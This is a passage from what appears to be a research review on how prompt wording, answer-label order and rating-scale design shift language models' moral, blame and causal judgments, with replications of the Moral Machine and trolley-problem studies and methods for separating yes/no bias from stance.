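Yu and colleagues asked about responsibility and blame on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, SAB-Bench, has 7,639 questions in English and Chinese, 4,776 about constructed vignettes and 2,863 about conflicts rewritten from Reddit posts. In one vignette, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning inside building A. The platoon leader, who knows about the workers, chooses building A, and a soldier who also knows carries out the strike, which injures them. The model must say how responsible each of the three is and how much each is to blame.

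Yu and colleagues kept a question only if their two experts had given it the same label. This rule removed 1,161 of the original 8,800 questions, including 17% of those based on Reddit posts and 11% of those based on vignettes. It makes exact agreement easy to define, but a model is most likely to change its answer when it is nearly balanced between two labels. If experts tend to disagree on those same questions, the filter will make models appear more stable than they are on ordinary conflicts. MoCa, by contrast, kept its contested stories and treated "ambiguous" as an answer.

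Even on these agreed cases, models often differed from the experts. The best model overall, Grok-4.3, matched them on 58% of questions. The 32 models averaged 43.1% for responsibility and 39.8% for blame. A baseline that always gave the most common responsibility label scored 40.9%, only 2.2 points below the models' average for responsibility.

The appendices give separate results for each of the four ways of answering, from direct answers to working through five factors. Averaged over all models and both judgments, accuracy ranged only from 40.3% for revision to 43.1% for step-by-step reasoning. Some individual models varied more. Gemma3-1B's accuracy on responsibility rose from 16.1% with direct answers to 39.1% with step-by-step reasoning. Gemini-3.5-flash had a rank correlation with the experts on blame of 0.49 when it answered directly, and between 0.67 and 0.69 with the other three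 methods. Grok-4.3's accuracy on blame stayed within two points across the four methods.

The choice of method could also reverse which of two models did better. On responsibility, Step-3.7-flash scored 2.9 points higher than MiMo-v2.5 when both reasoned step by step, but 7.3 points lower when both first worked through the five factors. These instructions change the model's reasoning as well as the wording of the prompt, so a change in accuracy doesn't prove a fault, but a ranking of models holds only for the method that produced it.

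A prompt change can also change a model's answers without changing its score. GPT-5-nano matched the experts on 53.04% of responsibility questions both when it answered directly and when it worked through the five factors. The two sets of answers could be identical, or they could differ on as many as 94% of the questions, if each was right on every question the other got wrong. Only a flip rate, calculated question by question, would show how many answers changed.

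The three studies left different parts of the prompt untested:

| Study | Judgment | What varied in the prompt | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Cause, permissibility | Personas and automatically chosen opening sentences, for two models | The yes-or-no question about each story |
| Xiang and colleagues | Blame, credit, bonus | The order of the contestants | The wording of each question, the 0–10 scale and its anchor labels |
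| Yu and colleagues | Responsibility, blame | The language and the method of reasoning | The wording of each question, the four labels and their order |

### Moral choices that followed the answer labels

In the Moral Machine experiment, people decide whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail. Takemoto gave language models similar choices, describing two outcomes in each prompt, "Case 1" and "Case 2", and asking which was better for autonomous driving. Takemoto reported that most of the models, like people, favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. The models were not asked who caused the deaths or who deserved blame for them.

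Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, first repeated the study with one of its models, Llama-2-7B-chat, using 50,000 scenarios and the original settings, and got virtually identical results. They then replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", keeping the scenarios and their order the same. The model now almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

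A model that always chooses (B) should appear to have no preferences if each kind of victim is equally likely to appear in either case. Oh and Demberg therefore checked how Takemoto's program generated the scenarios, and found that choosing the first case favoured the larger group in 6,256 scenarios and the smaller group in only 2,086. A model that always chose the first case would have seemed to prefer larger groups three times out of four, and one that always chose the second would have seemed to prefer smaller groups just as often. Species, age, social status, fitness and gender had similar imbalances. When the choice was between passengers and pedestrians, or between swerving and driving on, each option always appeared in the same case.

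This error matters more than any single paraphrase because rerunning the same program would reproduce the false result every time. Oh and Demberg corrected it and tested eight models on balanced scenarios. Two versions of OLMo chose Case 2 in 99% and 96% of scenarios and showed almost no preference on many dimensions. Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had more consistent preferences, but these differed substantially from the ones Takemoto had reported.

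The next tests varied the prompt's wording on four open-weight models. They used eight versions of the prompt, each with both sets of labels, for 16 prompts in total. The table shows the percentage of valid answers that changed from the original prompt under some of these prompts. All of those shown use the "Case" labels except the one in the first row. The last row gives the percentage of scenarios on which each model made the same choice under all 16 prompts.

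| Change to the prompt | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels become (A) and (B) | 53 | 38 | 36 | 20 |
| "Case 2" printed before "Case 1" | 65 | 10 | 39 | 37 |
| Scenarios exchange places | 52 | 78 | 43 | 19 |
| Three hash signs between sections | 22 | 12 | 28 | 11 |
| "Respond with one word" becomes a question | 69 | 9 | 30 | 11 |
| "Better for you", not "for autonomous driving" | 14 | 11 | 36 | 14 |
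| Same choice under all 16 prompts | 0 | 0.01 | 1.3 | 12.6 |

A model that guessed at random would change about half its answers when the prompt changed. Rates of change well above that come from a consistent bias that the new prompt reverses. For example, Llama-2-7B mostly chose Case 1 under the original prompt. When the new prompt used (A) and (B) labels and told it never to start with "I", it always chose (B), changing 97% of its valid answers.

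Mistral-7B changed only 10% of its answers when the labels were swapped, but 78% when the scenarios were swapped. Oh and Demberg attribute this to a preference for a particular label. Position bias seems a better explanation, because the model mostly chose the same position after either swap. That meant choosing the same scenario when only the labels moved, and the other scenario when the scenarios changed places.

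The smaller figures for Llama-3.1-70B are harder to interpret because the comparison has no row for repeating the original prompt. The temperature was 0.6, so identical prompts would also have produced some changes. A model that makes one choice 94% of the time will give different answers in about 11% of pairs of runs, which is as large as the effect of the hash signs. The 37% change after the labels were swapped is much too large to be explained by this random variation, unless the model was close to guessing. Agreement under all 16 prompts is also a demanding standard. If every choice had a 94% chance of matching the model's usual answer, only about 37% of scenarios would meet it, although the observed 12.6% is still far lower.

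Llama-3.1-70B's consistency depended heavily on the choice it faced. Oh and Demberg selected scenarios that differed on a single dimension and tested them with three prompts: the original, a variant with "Case" labels, and the same variant with lettered labels. They counted an answer as changed unless the model made the same choice all three times. On average, 16% of answers changed when the choice was between humans and pets, and 70% when it was between men and women. Answering at random would produce a change 75% of the time.

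As a check, Oh and Demberg wrote scenarios in which one outcome killed people and the other spared them. Llama-3.1-70B chose to spare them 99% of the time with the "Case" labels and 94% with the lettered ones. With the lettered labels, the rate fell to 79% when "(B)" came before "(A)". Llama-2-7B averaged 90% with the "Case" labels and 51% with the lettered ones, which is no better than chance, so much of its instability in the dilemmas came from failing to use the answer format.

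Oh and Demberg conclude that the larger models understand the task but are incapable of moral reasoning about dilemmas. Their data would fit equally well if the models had no preference between saving men and saving women. A model without a preference must still pick one when the prompt offers only two options, and a trivial detail may then decide its answer. Few people would call that indifference a moral failing, but it is a mistake to report the resulting choices as a preference. One model, Llama-2-13B-chat, usually replied that it could not choose. Oh and Demberg consider that a good response, but they followed Takemoto's method and excluded the model for giving too few valid answers.

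The wording tests did not include GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and all the models are now several generations old, so the flip rates can't be assumed to hold for current models. But the imbalance in the scenarios would distort the results of any model with even a moderate position bias.

### The trolley problem under four wordings

The second replication concerns a claim by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave "decisively more utilitarian" answers than GPT-4o, a model that does not reason before it replies. They compared the models on two classic dilemmas. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the larger group is to push someone off a bridge. "Yes" counted as the utilitarian answer to both.

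The original study's trolley prompt did not describe the case. It contained a statement that the model knew the trolley problem, the question "Should I pull the lever?", and a request for "Yes or No" and the number of deaths. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the study with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two newer reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, using a thousand requests per model and dilemma. The results followed the same broad pattern as before, and the reasoning models answered "yes" more often than GPT-4o.

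Himmelreich then tried four wordings, with 100 requests for each combination of wording, model and dilemma. The first was the original. The second reversed the options to "No or Yes". The third replaced the reference to the trolley problem with a description of the case. The fourth replaced "Should I pull the lever?" with "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" The table gives the percentage of "yes" replies.

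| Dilemma and model | Original | "No or Yes" | Case described | "Morally permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Trolley, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
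| Footbridge, o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

The original finding on the trolley problem did not hold. GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, answered "yes" every time to the original prompt, and GPT-4o gave the same answer as the other models once the prompt described the case.

The wordings are not all equally close in meaning, though Himmelreich calls them semantically equivalent. Someone can think pulling the lever is permissible and still not advise it, so "Is it permissible?" and "Should I?" can consistently get different answers. The rise from 14% to 99% would therefore not show by itself that GPT-4o was unstable.

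The described version, which raised the figure to 100%, is a better test because it kept the request for advice. It is not a perfect paraphrase either, since the original prompt left the model to recall how many people were on each track, and the trolley problem has many variants. Still, a person who knew the standard case would learn nothing new from the description, so GPT-4o's change is good evidence that its answers depend on the prompt.

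Reversing the order of "Yes or No" is the only change that plainly preserves the meaning. It made no difference to GPT-4o's rate of "yes" on the trolley problem. On the footbridge case, it hardly changed the reasoning models' rates of "yes", but they refused much less often and answered "no" more often, which a table of "yes" rates alone would not show. Refusals from o3-mini fell from 86% to 52%, and its "no" answers rose from 12% to 46%. For o3, refusals fell from 55% to 28% and "no" answers rose from 40% to 66%.

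According to Himmelreich, the request for advice triggered safety refusals in GPT-4o, and these masked a utilitarian disposition. The replies only partly support this. Under the original trolley prompt, 14% were "yes", 17% were "no", 48% discussed the dilemma without a clear answer and 21% were refusals. If the refusals had only hidden a settled "yes", nearly all the clear answers should have been "yes", but fewer than half were. The version that described the dilemma also asked for advice but produced no refusals, so the lack of a description in the original prompt seems to have mattered at least as much as the request for advice.

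The claim about reasoning models partly holds on the footbridge case. When the prompt described the case, o3-mini answered "yes" 71% of the time and o3 43%, while the two other models never did. But with the permissibility wording, GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 92%, and o3 had only 9%. A researcher who used only that wording could have reported that reasoning makes models less utilitarian. GPT-4o-mini's 92% is suspect, because on the trolley problem it kept answering "yes" when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

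GPT-4o's answers changed a lot with the wording of the trolley problem, but it never answered "yes" to the footbridge case. So a model's stable answers on one story don't guarantee stable answers on another, even with the same set of wordings.

The answers also varied by date. On 5 March 2026, GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original trolley prompt in 30.3% of 1,000 requests. Nine days later, the same version answered "yes" to the identical prompt in 14% of 100 requests. The gap is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl had obtained 41.5% from that version. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters, which operate outside the model, but could not check without the identifier OpenAI supplies for its serving set-up, which the study did not record.

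The requests for all four versions went out on the same day, so this drift does not explain the effect of wording. It does affect how much variation to expect when the wording stays the same. Repeating a prompt many times in one session would have given a stable figure for GPT-4o on either date, but that figure could not have been used to predict the one on the other date.

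## Experiments on rating scales and anchor labels

Unlike a single yes-or-no reply, a rating can distinguish a model that barely favours "yes" from one that is certain. It can also show that a model blames one character somewhat more than another when it would call both blameworthy, and reveal changes too small to change the verdict. But the rating also depends on how the model uses numbers and labels, which may have little to do with the story.

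### Favoured numbers, middle options and last labels

Models often use only a few of the numbers on a scale. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), a paper on predicting ratings from survey comments, reviews earlier evidence that scores bunch around a few preferred values. In an extreme case from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar-exam essays on a scale with half points, and all 15 of the scores used to compare graders were either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so the problem lay in turning the analysis into a number. If a model used a blame scale in this way, a small edit to the prompt would either leave its rating unchanged or move it by four points.

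The numbers that models favour depend on the task. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that models choosing freely from a range up to 100 picked multiples of 10 about as often as chance before instruction tuning (the training that teaches them to follow requests), but almost never after it. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) found that when models score texts, their scores cluster on whole numbers and on the midpoint of the scale. A researcher therefore can't measure a model's favourite numbers in one task and correct for them in another.

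Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, tested whether language models favour the middle of a rating scale. They asked nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, and asked each version of a question 25 times. *QSTN* (2025), a later paper on software for such tests, reports that 67% of the models chose the middle option significantly more often than expected on five-point scales, and 89% did on eleven-point scales.

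The expected rate assumes that answers are spread evenly over the options, so it falls from 20% with five points to 9% with eleven. A model that chose the middle a fifth of the time on both scales would match the expected rate on the shorter one but exceed it on the longer one, so this result does not show that the pull towards the middle grows with the length of the scale. A middle answer can also reflect a sincere moderate opinion. Comparing scales with and without a middle option is more informative, and adding one to a four-point scale moved all nine models' answers towards the centre.

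The order of the labels had a larger effect. Rupprecht and colleagues reversed the labels but not the numbers, so that 1 meant "not important" instead of "very important" and the highest number meant "very important". All nine models favoured whichever label came last. Llama-3.1-8B chose one option more than 20 times as often when it came last. Because the last label also had the highest number, the models may have favoured high numbers as well as the last position.

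*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) made a similar reversal with a small 3.5-billion-parameter model, and the average answer moved by about a fifth of the scale. Using each order for half the requests cancels a constant bias, whichever of the two causes it has. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which compares people's and models' ratings of vignettes, includes the reversed labels for this reason.

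The words on the labels matter too. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which also used World Values Survey questions, found that models consistently preferred "somewhat important" to "moderately important" and tended to avoid "rather important". If the same preferences apply to blame, replacing "moderately to blame" with "somewhat to blame" could change how often models choose that point on the scale, though few readers would see much difference between the two labels.

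### The most likely number and the weighted mean

A researcher who can see the model's probabilities must also decide how to turn them into one rating. Xiang and colleagues used the probability-weighted mean. If a model gives "5" a probability of 40% and "10" a probability of 60%, that mean is 8, while the most likely rating is 10.

Whether a study reports the most likely rating or the probability-weighted mean affects how stable the model looks. Suppose a model gives "10" a probability of 60% and "5" a probability of 40%. If a paraphrase swaps the two probabilities, the most likely rating drops from 10 to 5, while the weighted mean drops only from 8 to 7. If a paraphrase raises the probability of "10" to 95%, the most likely rating stays at 10, while the weighted mean rises from 8 to 9.75. The most likely rating can therefore exaggerate a small shift between two almost equally probable ratings,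 and it doesn't reflect even a large shift if the same rating remains the most probable.

The weighted mean also has a weakness, because it gives the same rating to the torn model, which would never write 8, and to a model that puts all its probability on "8". Reporting the standard deviation of the rating distribution alongside the mean would distinguish the two models, since it is about 2.4 for the torn model and 0 for the other.

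Evidence from models that grade other models' replies favours the weighted mean. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the weighted mean was more accurate than the most likely number in 92 of 120 comparisons. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found in *JudgeMoE* that using the whole distribution usually worked better. If a commercial model's probabilities are unavailable, a researcher can approximate the weighted mean by averaging many replies at temperature 1, whereas a single reply at temperature 0 gives only the most likely number.

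### Changing the range of the scale

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same replies on 13 numerical ranges without changing the rest of the prompt. They then converted every score to a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the average scores on some of the ranges for replies to difficult open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) and replies to requests with explicit instructions (IFEval).

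| Range | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | 83.2 |
| 0 to 10 | 93.3 | 81.4 |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 | 82.5 |
| −5 to 5 | 97.6 | 82.0 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 | 77.2 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 | 77.6 |

The two ranges researchers use most, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, gave almost the same averages. The narrow, unusual ranges produced the lowest scores. Across all ranges, 14.2% of individual scores differed by more than 10 points from the score on the 0-to-5 scale. Such differences were more common on tasks that call for judgment (19.9%) than on tasks with a checkable answer (11.8%).

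A scale's endpoints can affect scores more than its width. After conversion to a 0-to-100 scale, an average of 16.0% of scores from a 6.0-to-7.0 scale differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0-to-5 scale, compared with 81.5% from a 6.2-to-7.2 scale. A preference for whole numbers would explain much of this difference, because a 7 for an excellent reply converts to 100 points on the first scale but only 80 on the second.

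Some of the smaller differences may be random variation. Kim and colleagues report results for the range 0.74 to 1.48 in two analyses, and the share of Arena-Hard scores that moved by more than 10 points was 28.8% in one and 13.8% in the other.

Jo and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna, on 11,700 texts. The models rated the political leaning of news sentences, the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments. They used 16 scales, which differed in the number of points (3, 5, 11 or 21), whether they allowed decimals, and whether they included negative numbers. Changing one of these features moved a score by about a tenth of the scale on average and put about 20% of texts in a different third of the scale.

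Part of this movement is unavoidable because a three-point scale without decimals allows only three scores. A text that would get 0.7 on a finer scale from 0 to 1 must move by at least 0.2. The models also ran with random sampling, so the figures include some ordinary variation between runs, which Jo and colleagues did not measure.

Toxicity ratings were the least stable. Between 29% and 40% of the comments changed category, depending on the scale feature, compared with 13% to 15% of the news sentences and 8% to 10% of the reviews. Negative numbers had the largest effect. On scales with decimals, models put 47% to 52% of comments in the most toxic third when the scale was centred on 0, but 12% to 22% when it had no negative numbers.

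Jo and colleagues suggest that the models treated 0 as "not toxic" even when the scale continued below it. A comment that a model rates as slightly toxic might then get a 2 on a scale from −5 to 5, which is 70% of the way up, whereas a 2 on a scale from 0 to 10 is only 20% of the way up. Zero is a natural midpoint for political leaning and sentiment, which run between two opposites, but toxicity runs from none to a great deal.

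Blame resembles toxicity in this respect, so a blame scale with negative numbers could cause the same confusion unless the negative half clearly stands for praise. This is only an analogy, since none of these experiments tested blame ratings. No one has measured how changing the range or the anchor labels affects a model's blame ratings.

Detailed scoring criteria barely changed the models' sensitivity to the scale, and more reasoning reduced it only slightly. In the three models that Jo and colleagues tested at several levels of reasoning, the average movement of scores was 0.006 to 0.016 smaller at the highest level than at the lowest.

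No single scale consistently agrees best with human judgments. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the closest agreement with human graders on a 0 to 5 scale and the weakest on a 0 to 10 scale. But Liu and colleagues found that the best range depended on the model and the dataset. Jo and colleagues found that three-point scales without decimals gave the best average agreement with human labels for political leaning and the worst for sentiment.

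### Averaging over 24 forms of one question

If no form of the question is clearly right, a researcher can use many forms and average the answers. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, did this for 20 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save others. (This is a separate study from *Same Judgment, Different Yes* by Huang, Lu and Cai.) The experiment measured moral acceptability rather than blame. It covered ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, some at several levels of reasoning, for a total of 23 configurations.

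Each dilemma has two possible courses of action. One course follows a cost–benefit calculation, and its complement follows a moral rule. The model rated the courses in separate requests under 24 conditions, which combined:

- Scale: 0 to 10, or 0 to 100.
- Anchor direction: the top number means either "totally acceptable" or "totally unacceptable".
- Wording: whether the course is acceptable, whether it is right, or whether one should take it.
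- Course: the cost–benefit action, or its complement.

Huang converted each rating to an acceptability between 0 and 1, so that an 8 counts as 0.8 when 10 means "totally acceptable" and as 0.2 when 10 means "totally unacceptable". The model's stance on a dilemma is then

θ = mean acceptability of the action − mean acceptability of its complement.

The stance is +1 if the model rates the cost–benefit action totally acceptable and its complement totally unacceptable, and −1 if it does the opposite. If the average rating is 0.3 for the cost–benefit action and 0.8 for its complement, the stance is −0.5.

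The averaging and the subtraction cancel different errors. If a model tends to pick high numbers, both courses look more acceptable under one anchor direction and less acceptable under the other, so averaging the two directions removes the effect. If a model rates every course leniently, that leniency adds the same amount to both averages, and the subtraction removes it. But the subtraction also discards information, because a model that rates both courses fully acceptable gets a stance of 0, as does one that rates both completely unacceptable.

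On a dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash's stance was +0.99, while the other models averaged −0.67. Reversing the anchors showed that this gap reflects a different moral position rather than a preference for high numbers, because the model gave high numbers when they meant "acceptable" and low numbers when low numbers did.

For each configuration, Huang also measured how much the stance varied between equivalent forms of the question, after removing the variation between repeated runs. This spread ranged from 0.10 to 0.21 on the axis from −1 to +1, with a median of 0.14. A spread of that size leaves little doubt about which course a model prefers if its average stance on a dilemma is −0.7, but if the average is +0.05, a study that uses only one form could easily report the opposite preference. The spread is small compared with the effects of up to 0.9 that Huang found with yes-or-no questions.

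Repeating a prompt would not have revealed most of this variation. In the median configuration, differences between runs accounted for less than 10% of the variation in stance between forms. Even at temperature 1, 40% of the repeated prompts produced the same rating every time. A researcher with a fixed budget would therefore learn more from new forms of the question than from more runs of the same form.

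Wording alone accounted for 44.6% of the variation between forms, anchor direction for 19.9%, and the combination of the two for 25.3%. The choice between 0–10 and 0–100 scales accounted for only 2% to 3%, which fits the nearly identical averages that Kim and colleagues obtained on those scales. Some of the variation due to wording is not error, because "acceptable", "right" and "should" differ slightly in meaning.

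Researchers could vary the scale, anchors and wording of a blame question in the same way. The subtraction would be harder to replicate, since "How much blame does Billy deserve?" has no complementary course of action. Researchers could subtract Suzy's blame from Billy's, but that would measure how the model divides blame between the children rather than how much it assigns to either.

### Seeing a cause where the data show none

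The clearest case of a possible scale effect on causal ratings comes from research on the illusion of causality, the belief that one thing causes another when the evidence doesn't support it. Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, tested three models in three ways:

- Headlines: The model wrote a headline for each of 1,000 research abstracts about meaningless correlations, as a journalist and then as a senior researcher. The team counted headlines that made a causal claim, including hedged ones.
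- Effectiveness: The model read 1,000 sets of 20 to 100 patient records in which people recovered equally often with and without a treatment. It rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100.
- Superstition: The model read two people's testimonies about a belief, such as that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. The testimonies contained evidence against the belief. It rated from 0 to 100 how likely the outcome was, given the supposed cause.

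| Result | GPT-4o-mini | Claude-3.5-Sonnet | Gemini-1.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal headlines, as journalist | 35.4% | 17.5% | 28.9% |
| Causal headlines, as researcher | 30.1% | 12.9% | 30.9% |
| Mean effectiveness rating | 75.2 | 43.5 | 33.8 |
| Effectiveness ratings of exactly 0 | 0% | 12.1% | 28.5% |
| Mean likelihood rating, superstition | 57.0 | 27.3 | 13.7 |

Carro and colleagues describe the bias in headlines as comparable to that of human writers, who exaggerated in 22% of press releases in an earlier study. They describe the bias on the 0–100 scale as significantly higher. The two kinds of result are hard to compare because a headline counts as biased only if it makes a causal claim, whereas any rating above 0 counts as biased. By that rule, 71.5% of Gemini-1.5-Pro's effectiveness ratings were biased. Ratings also can't go below 0, so even random variation around a belief of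 "no effect" would look like bias.

The anchor labels add to the problem. The prompt defined 0 as "non-effective", 50 as "quite effective" and 100 as "totally effective", and offered no way to answer that the evidence was insufficient. A rating of 50 might well have reflected uncertainty, but it counted as a strong illusion. The median rating was 50 for both Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Gemini-1.5-Pro.

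An answer of 0 is not always the only sensible one. In one published example, half the patients recovered in both groups: 13 of the 26 who took the medicine and 3 of the 6 who did not. The comparison group is so small that these results cannot rule out a real effect.

The scale is unlikely to fully explain these ratings. GPT-4o-mini's mean was 75, far above the midpoint, and it never answered 0. All three models also rated the superstitions much lower on the same numerical range, so their ratings depended on the task as well.

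Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied the effectiveness ratings again in a second paper, also titled *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, using the same three models and running each of 1,000 cases ten times. The medians were 75.7, 50 and 45, in the order of the table. Ratings were no lower for invented medicines than for real ones, so knowledge of real drugs does not explain the result. The repeated runs also make chance an unlikely explanation, but the scale and its labels were the same as before. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may avoid extreme values, which would produce an apparent illusion, and propose a yes-or-no version as future work.

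Neither study can therefore separate the effects of the scale from those of the task. A study would separate them if it asked about the same patient records in a yes-or-no format and on a scale with a "cannot tell" option. It would also help to include records of treatments that really worked. If a model rated those at 75 too, its ratings would show little about its causal judgment.

### Likelihood ratings under irrelevant text

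Other studies used a 0–100 scale to test whether models reason consistently from stated causes. Their problems describe collider networks, in which two independent causes can produce the same effect. In one problem, high urbanisation and low interest in religion can each cause high social mobility. The prompt gives the model some of the facts, and the model rates how likely another is. These ratings measure inference from known causes, not judgments about who or what caused an outcome.

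Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, compared ratings from four models with those from 48 people. The rank correlation with people's ratings was about 0.63 for Claude-3-Opus and GPT-4o, 0.46 for GPT-3.5 and 0.37 for Gemini-Pro. GPT-4o's average ratings covered the whole scale, while people's covered only 66 points. GPT-4o was also the most inclined to answer 0. The models gave a number, whereas people moved a slider that started at 50. Dettki and colleagues suggest that this starting point kept people's answers near the middle. If so, a mean absolute error would overstate the disagreement between models and people.

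Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, extended the comparison to more than 20 models and varied the prompt in three ways. Some prompts replaced meaningful names with random strings, some contained irrelevant sentences, and some told the model to reason step by step before giving its rating. The study tested all eight combinations at temperature 0.

One test checked whether models "explain away" one cause when another is present. When mobility is high, low interest in religion is less likely if urbanisation is also high than if it is low, because urbanisation already accounts for the mobility. People's ratings of that likelihood dropped by only about 10 points, while most models' ratings dropped much more. Irrelevant text reduced the drop in many models, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored it.

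The effect of the prompt depended strongly on the model. Gemini-2.5-pro's pattern of ratings hardly changed across the eight conditions, while the pattern of Gemini-2.5-flash-lite's ratings varied considerably when it answered directly and much less when it reasoned first. But stability did not make the ratings more like people's. Gemini-2.5-pro treated the stated causes as almost sufficient for the effect in every condition, whereas people allowed more for causes that the prompt had not mentioned.

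## Experiments on yes/no questions and answer labels

A yes-or-no question records even a slight preference as a plain yes or no, so a small bias towards one of the two answers can reverse the result. The experiments below measured that bias with questions about what someone should do in a moral dilemma or whether the model approved of an act. None of the questions were about who caused an outcome or who was to blame for it.

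### Preferring inaction and preferring "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people's decisions with those of several models, which either gave advice or answered as if they were research participants. In the first study, 285 people from a representative US sample responded to 22 dilemmas. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, meaning they more often endorsed doing nothing over acting.

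The second study reworded the questions and found another bias. Most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so their advice flipped when the wording was reversed. People did not show this bias. The published paper reports a sample of 474 people for this study, while Cheung and colleagues' earlier preprint reported 490. The preprint also named GPT-4o as the only model without the bias. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

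404 Media describes a case in which someone must decide whether to leave a meeting to help another person. One version of the question asks about leaving to help, and the other about staying rather than helping. The two biases predict different answers:

| Respondent | "Do you leave to help?" | "Do you stay rather than help?" |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently favours helping | yes | no |
| Has an omission bias | no | yes |
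| Has a bias towards "no" | no | no |

The respondent with an omission bias advises staying in both cases, as many people would, while the one with a bias towards "no" advises staying in the first case and leaving in the second. If a study used only the first question, the two respondents would look identical.

In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. They concluded that both biases probably come from this training. If so, the biases could differ a great deal between companies and model generations, since each company fine-tunes its models differently.

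### Separating the word, its position and the verdict

A model may answer "no" to both a question and its reversed version for several reasons. It may favor the word "no". It may choose whichever option the prompt prints last, which is "no" in the usual instruction to "answer yes or no". Or it may tend to reject whatever the question proposes, in which case it would still do so if the answers were labeled "A" and "B". Reversing the question does not distinguish these explanations, because "no" is still the negative word, the last option and the rejecting verdict. Repetition doesn't help either, since hundreds of repeated requests per dilemma did not average out the shift toward "no" in Huang, Cheung and colleagues' experiments.

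Huang, whose graded ratings of 20 dilemmas appear in the previous section, designed a set of yes-or-no prompts to tell the explanations apart. Nineteen of the 20 stories match those of Cheung and colleagues word for word. The basic prompt asks "Do you APPROVE" of the cost–benefit course of action, and a second prompt changes only "APPROVE" to "OPPOSE". Each pair appears once with "yes or no" and once with "no or yes".

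Let p₊ be the rate at which the model sides with the cost–benefit course when that takes a "yes", and p₋ the rate when it takes a "no". Two numbers then summarise the pair:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The first, z, measures the model's stance with the answer bias removed, from −1 (always against the cost–benefit course) to +1 (always for it). The second, b, measures that bias and is negative if the model leans towards "no". An omission bias raises or lowers p₊ and p₋ together, so it changes z and leaves b at 0.

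Here is a constructed example for one dilemma:

| Printed order | "Yes" to "approve" | "Yes" to "oppose" | p₊ | p₋ | z | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes or no" | 30% | 10% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| "no or yes" | 50% | 30% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

A researcher who asked only the first "approve" question would report that the model rejects the act 70% of the time, but with only the first "oppose" question, the report would be that it accepts the act 90% of the time. The balanced stance is +0.2 in both rows, a mild preference for the act.

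Comparing the two values of b also separates the effect of position from the effect of wording. Their average, −0.4, is the part of the bias that remains when "no" moves to the front. Half their difference, −0.2, is the part that depends on the order of the options, and its minus sign means a bias towards the last option. The two parts add up to −0.6, the bias that the usual "yes or no" prompt would show, which Huang calls the apparent bias.

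The −0.4 still mixes any preference for the word "no" with any preference for the rejecting verdict. To separate them, Huang replaced the answer words with arbitrary labels, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no. Each dilemma has eight such prompts, which cover every combination of two verbs, two meanings for the letters and two print orders. A model that always picks B, or always picks the last option, gives equal numbers of affirmative and negative verdicts across the eight prompts. Any remaining imbalance is a preference for affirming or rejecting itself, which Huang calls verdict attachment.

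Anyone who treats "approve" and "oppose" as opposites must say yes to exactly one of them, so half of their answers across the two questions will be affirmative. Each bias b corresponds to an affirmative share of (1 + b)/2. In the first row of the example, the model answers "yes" 30% and 10% of the time, an average of 20%, which matches b = −0.6.

### Similar stances, different biases

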